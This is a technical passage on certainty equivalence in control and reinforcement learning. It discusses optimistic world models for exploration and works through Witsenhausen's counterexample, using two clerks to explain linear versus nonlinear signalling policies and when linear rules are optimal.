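The favourable result for simple noise depends on the smoothness of the linear-quadratic problem. Nearby models have nearby optimal gains, and a small deviation provides information about the system while worsening performance only slightly. Simchowitz and Foster point out that in problems with discrete states and actions, random exploration can take exponentially long in the horizon. If reaching a reward requires ten correct two-way choices in a row, random choices succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. With twenty choices, they succeed about once in a million.

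### Learned models in reinforcement learning

Some recent reinforcement-learning systems learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic World Models* that the usual training procedure is a form of certainty equivalence. The system acts and stores what it observes, fits the world model to these data, and then improves its policy on trajectories simulated with the model, as if the model were correct. This procedure ignores uncertainty about the model, but it does not replace outcomes with their means, because the simulated trajectories are random.

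Learning can therefore stall, especially in tasks where rewards are rare. If the model's training data contain no rewards from some part of a game, its predictions won't steer the policy there. Common systems add randomness to their actions, but Mete and colleagues argue that this is often not enough. They instead adapted Kumar and Becker's bias. During training, they raise the probability that the model assigns to simulated transitions followed by higher rewards than expected. Ordinary training on observed data limits how far these predictions can depart from that data, and a further term discourages the model from assigning too much probability to a single outcome.

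They added this bias to two existing systems, DreamerV3 and STORM, without changing the networks. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited experience, DreamerV3's average score rose from 97 to 153 per cent of the human score. In *Private Eye*, a game with rare rewards, the modified version scored nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million samples. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another game that is hard to explore, both versions scored the same.

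These results are evidence that certainty-equivalent learning with a little added randomness is not enough in such games, although it achieves the best possible rate in linear-quadratic control. Kumar and Becker's convergence guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes that the computer finds the exact biased estimate and the exact optimal policy for it, and neural networks trained in small steps find neither. A few very high scores can also heavily influence an average over games, so the size of the improvement in a new task is hard to predict.

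## Two controllers that do not share information

Certainty equivalence in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem relies on a controller that can subtract the effect of all past controls. If two controllers act in turn and the second does not know what the first observed, the second cannot subtract the effect of the first's control. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave a two-step example of this kind in which the best control rules are nonlinear, even though the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and all the randomness is Gaussian.

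### A day clerk and a night clerk

Suppose the paint shop employs two clerks. In the morning the stock deviates from its target by x₀, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The day clerk knows x₀ exactly and changes the stock by u₁, at a cost of k²u₁². (In this section k is a price, not the number of the week.) The night clerk counts the stock with a normal error v of variance 1, and can then change it by any amount u₂ free of charge:

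x₁ = x₀ + u₁,

y = x₁ + v,

x₂ = x₁ + u₂.

The clerks want to minimise E(k²u₁² + x₂²). They can agree on their rules beforehand, but at night the second clerk sees only the count y. Most studies use k = 0.2 and σ = 5 as a benchmark. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) points out that multiplying σ and the standard deviation of the counting error by the same factor only rescales the solution, so papers that assume a different counting error are still comparable.

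In the deterministic model the count is exact, so the night clerk can remove the whole deviation at no cost and the day clerk should do nothing. If the clerks apply this policy to the real problem, the day clerk still does nothing and the night clerk subtracts the best estimate of the stock, which is 25/26 of the count. The expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615, slightly less than the variance of the counting error.

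Other linear rules hardly improve on this. If the day clerk removes a fraction a of the deviation, x₁ has variance P = (1 − a)²σ², and the night clerk's best rule is again linear and leaves an error of P/(P + 1). At the benchmark the total is

a² + 25(1 − a)²/(25(1 − a)² + 1).

Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the minimum is exactly 0.96. The day clerk attains it by removing either 4 per cent or 96 per cent of the deviation.

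### Using the stock as a message

In Witsenhausen's strategy, the day clerk instead brings the stock to exactly +5 if x₀ is positive and −5 if negative. The night clerk only has to tell these two values apart, and misjudges them only if the counting error exceeds five standard deviations. The day clerk's expected cost is 0.04·E(5 − |x₀|)² = 0.4042, and the night clerk's errors add 0.00002. The total is less than half the best linear cost.

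The day clerk's control here both moves the stock and conveys to the night clerk where it is. Control theorists call the second effect signalling. A single controller may probe to improve its own later decisions, whereas the day clerk accepts a loss to inform the night clerk.

With two values, the day clerk often has to move the stock a long way. More values shorten the moves but are harder to tell apart. Suppose the day clerk moves the stock to the nearest multiple of d, and the night clerk rounds the count in the same way and subtracts the result. At the benchmark the cost is very nearly

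0.04·d²/12 + 2d²·Φ(−d/2),

where Φ(−d/2) is the probability that the counting error falls below −d/2. The first term is the price of rounding, and the second is the cost of reading the wrong multiple. A spacing of 5 costs 0.39, a spacing of 10 costs 0.33, and a spacing of 7, which is close to the best, costs only 0.19. With that spacing, a stock of 9.5 becomes 7. If the night clerk counts 7.8, the rounded count is 7, and the stock ends exactly on target.

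The table compares several policies. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) collected the earlier numerical results in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*.

| Policy at k = 0.2, σ = 5 | Day clerk's cost | Night clerk's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent rules | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rules (removing 4 per cent) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
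| Two values, ±5 (Witsenhausen) | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two values, ±3.99 (Bansal and Başar) | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Multiples of 7 | 0.1633 | 0.0228 | 0.1861 |
| Step policy of Lee, Lau and Ho | 0.1319 | 0.0354 | 0.1673 |
| Step policy of Kron and colleagues | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

Lee, Lau and Ho reported a cost of 0.1673 in 2001. Li, Marden and Shamma lowered it to 0.1671 in 2009, and Kron and colleagues to 0.16692. In 2017 Tseng and Tang reported an even lower cost from a local search. All these policies bring the stock close to one of a few levels. Most of the recent gains are in the fourth decimal place.

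Nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones by far more than they do at the benchmark. With k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.9999, while rounding to multiples of 10 has a cost of about 0.0009.

### Why the steps slope

The steps in the best numerical policies, which reach a cost of 0.167, slope slightly because the policies leave a small part of each deviation from the nearest level in place. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) found a cost of 0.1712 for a policy with levels at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8.

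A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the day clerk leaves a fraction s of the distance to the nearest level, and the night clerk reads the level correctly and subtracts it. For each unit of squared distance, the clerks then pay

k²(1 − s)² + s².

When s is small, the first term falls in proportion to s and the second rises in proportion to s², so a small slope always lowers the total cost. The best choice is s = k²/(1 + k²), about 0.04 at the benchmark. It saves about 4 per cent of the day clerk's cost, or 0.005, which is roughly the gap between 0.1712 and 0.167.

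### Rules that are best only one at a time

The steps are hard to find because each clerk's best reply to a linear rule is also linear. If the day clerk's rule is linear, all the variables are Gaussian, so the night clerk's best reply is linear. If the night clerk subtracts c·y, the expected squared error for a given x₁ is (1 − c)²x₁² + c². This is quadratic in x₁, so the day clerk's best reply is linear too. Two clerks who start with linear rules and take turns switching to their exact best replies will therefore never find the steps.

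Team theorists call a pair of rules person-by-person optimal if neither clerk can improve the result by changing only their own rule. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derive two coupled integral equations that such a pair must satisfy and present a fixed-point theorem for the existence and uniqueness of a solution. At the benchmark, three linear pairs satisfy the equations, with the day clerk leaving 4, 30 or 96 per cent of the deviation, so the solution cannot be unique without some further restriction. Solving the equations therefore produces candidates, and one still has to compare their costs.

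Kron and colleagues also improved one rule at a time, but they restricted the stock to a fine grid and started with a high price k, which they lowered in stages. They assumed nothing about the shape of the rules, and steps appeared once k fell to between 0.6 and 0.4. The method can still stop at a local optimum. Different random samples produced policies with slightly different numbers of steps and almost identical costs.

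### What the second controller would have to know

If the night clerk also knew x₀, they could work out u₁ from the agreed rule and add it to x₀ to get the exact stock without counting. The day clerk would have no reason to send a message and would do nothing, and the cost would fall from about 0.167 to zero. These certainty-equivalent rules would then be optimal. Zhu and Başar prove that whenever each controller knows everything its predecessors knew, the best rules are those of the deterministic problem, for any number of controllers in a row and for costs that also penalise intermediate stock levels.

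In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu identified a general condition under which the best rules are linear for linear-quadratic problems with Gaussian noise. The condition is that information is partially nested, meaning that whenever one controller's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew. The night clerk's information violates this condition because u₁ affects the count, but the count does not reveal x₀.

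Partial nesting guarantees linear rules, though not always certainty equivalence. Suppose instead that both clerks order at the same moment, each relying on a separate count, and together pay

(x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

Neither clerk affects the other's count, so the condition holds. If both knew x, each would order −x/3. Now let x and both counting errors have a standard deviation of 10. Each clerk's best estimate of x is half the count, and applying the deterministic rule to it gives a cost of 61.1. The best order is −0.4 times the estimate, which gives a cost of 60. Each clerk should correct a little more than the deterministic rule prescribes because the other's count has a different error, so the other will on average respond less strongly to the deviation the first clerk estimates. If the clerks pool their counts, they act as a single controller and certainty equivalence fully holds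 again.

Changing the cost can also make linear rules optimal again. Rajesh Bansal and Tamer Başar proved that linear rules are optimal in a family of such problems if the cost contains no product of the two decisions, as recounted in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026). For example, linear rules would be optimal if the night clerk only had to estimate the original deviation x₀, at a cost of k²u₁² + (x₀ + u₂)². The day clerk's action would still send a message through the stock, but the night clerk would no longer have to correct that stock.

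### When linear rules are optimal

Even in Witsenhausen's own problem, linear rules are sometimes best. Lu and Li prove exactly when. For σ up to ½ they are optimal at every price k. For larger σ they are optimal if and only if k is at least

k_c = (2 − q)·√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

| Initial spread σ | Lowest price k at which linear rules are optimal |
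|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | any positive price |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |

The threshold approaches 2 as σ grows. The benchmark price of 0.2 is far below it.

To show that linear rules fail below the threshold, Lu and Li change them only for very large deviations. Suppose the day clerk leaves a fraction α of every deviation, and take the states above some large value T. The tail of a normal distribution is so thin that nearly all of these states lie just above T. Let the day clerk move all of them to a single value cT, with c greater than 1, and let the night clerk treat any count near cT as exactly cT. For each such state the clerks now pay about k²(c − 1)²T², where they previously lost k²(1 − α)T². The change pays if

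c < 1 + √(1 − α),

provided that ordinary states produce counts near cT much more rarely than x₀ exceeds T. That requires c² > α² + 1/σ². If a suitable c exists, the linear rules are not optimal.

The proof of the other direction compares a linear rule with every possible distribution of x₁. When no suitable c exists, the night clerk's gain from a non-Gaussian distribution is always smaller than the day clerk's extra cost of creating it. Together, the two conditions cover every case.

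The result contradicts *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, which described k = 1, σ = 5 as a case where a linear rule is known to be optimal. The threshold for k at σ = 5 is 1.98. The mistake is understandable because the gains near the threshold come from extremely rare states. Lu and Li searched numerically for better rules at 106 parameter pairs below the threshold and found an improvement at only 39. A linear rule may therefore be good enough in practice well below the threshold, although it is not optimal there.

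Even the optimal linear rules are not certainty-equivalent. With k = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, they have the day clerk remove 96 per cent of the deviation, at a total cost of 0.0096. The rule derived from the deterministic model leaves the whole correction to the night clerk, who can barely distinguish the deviation from the counting error. The resulting cost is 0.2, about twenty times the linear optimum, so certainty equivalence can perform badly here even without nonlinear signalling.

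### When moving the stock is expensive

Under Witsenhausen's two-value policy, the mean squared order is at least 36 per cent of σ², whatever the two values are. If k is high, the clerks need a policy with smaller orders. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) therefore limits the number of different orders instead of the number of different stock levels. In the simplest version, the day clerk removes a fixed amount if x₀ is positive and adds the same amount if it is negative. Between jumps, the resulting stock still rises one for one with x₀.

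This suggests how the best step policies change with k², the weight on control. When the weight is small, the day clerk can use nearly flat steps, which are easy to read. When it is large, the slope approaches one and the stock stays close to where it was. The simple formula for the slope, k²/(1 + k²), has the same limits.

In simulations with σ² = 10, Zhao and colleagues found that several order sizes beat the best linear rule when the mean squared order was at most 17 per cent of σ². They concluded from this, and from the success of step policies at small k, that linear rules are suboptimal for every k at that σ. Lu and Li's theorem contradicts this conclusion for k above about 1.95.

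A check at very small orders supports the theorem. For a given small mean squared order, the reduction in the night clerk's error is proportional to the correlation between the order and x₀. A linear rule has perfect correlation, whereas a rule with one order size achieves only 80 per cent of the reduction, and no fixed number of sizes achieves all of it. Linear rules therefore outperform any rule with a fixed number of sizes once the penalty on control is large enough. Zhao and colleagues proved that the error initially falls infinitely steeply under both kinds of rule as effort increases from zero, but this does not show which kind is better.

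The clerks could do better still if they handled many independent stocks together and the night clerk waited for all the counts before acting. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2025), in *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder*, use error-correcting codes for this version. When σ² is about 6.7, a mean squared order of 38 per cent of σ² is enough to make the night clerk's average error as small as desired. The result does not apply to a single stock, because the code has to be spread across many stocks.

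### What remains unknown

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists for every k and σ, but nobody has written one down for the benchmark. Lu and Li show that, below the threshold, the ratio x₁/x₀ under an optimal rule keeps moving between two different limits as x₀ grows. An optimal rule therefore cannot be a "tame" function, a class that includes all formulas built from finitely many polynomial pieces. This means that no policy with a finite number of steps, flat or sloped, can be exactly optimal.

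Rounding to equally spaced levels is not optimal either, even with infinitely many levels, because the ratio then approaches one. If the optimal rule is a staircase, its steps must keep widening far from the target. The gaps between the seven levels found numerically already widen somewhat, from 6.15 to 6.65 to 7.0.

*Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) nevertheless shows that policies with finitely many values can come as close as desired to the optimal cost in Witsenhausen's problem. It is hard to find such policies and to know how close they are. The lowest cost found numerically is only an upper bound on the optimum, and the obvious lower bound, the cost with shared information, is zero. Piyush Grover, Se Yong Park and Anant Sahai obtained lower bounds within a constant factor of achievable costs for all parameters, but these do not determine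 the optimal cost in the benchmark case. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely.

Longer chains of controllers are less well understood. Zhu and Başar add a third clerk who also sees only a noisy count, and the second clerk's orders now cost the same as the first's. Even among linear rules, they found three local minima at the benchmark. The first clerk can remove most of the deviation, the first two can leave it to the third, or the first two can share the work. Sharing is best at the benchmark, with a cost of 0.901 compared with 0.958 for the others. It remains best only while σ² is between about 21.9 and 28.2, and the best rules change abruptly at either limit. How much nonlinear signalling could reduce the cost in such a chain is an open question.
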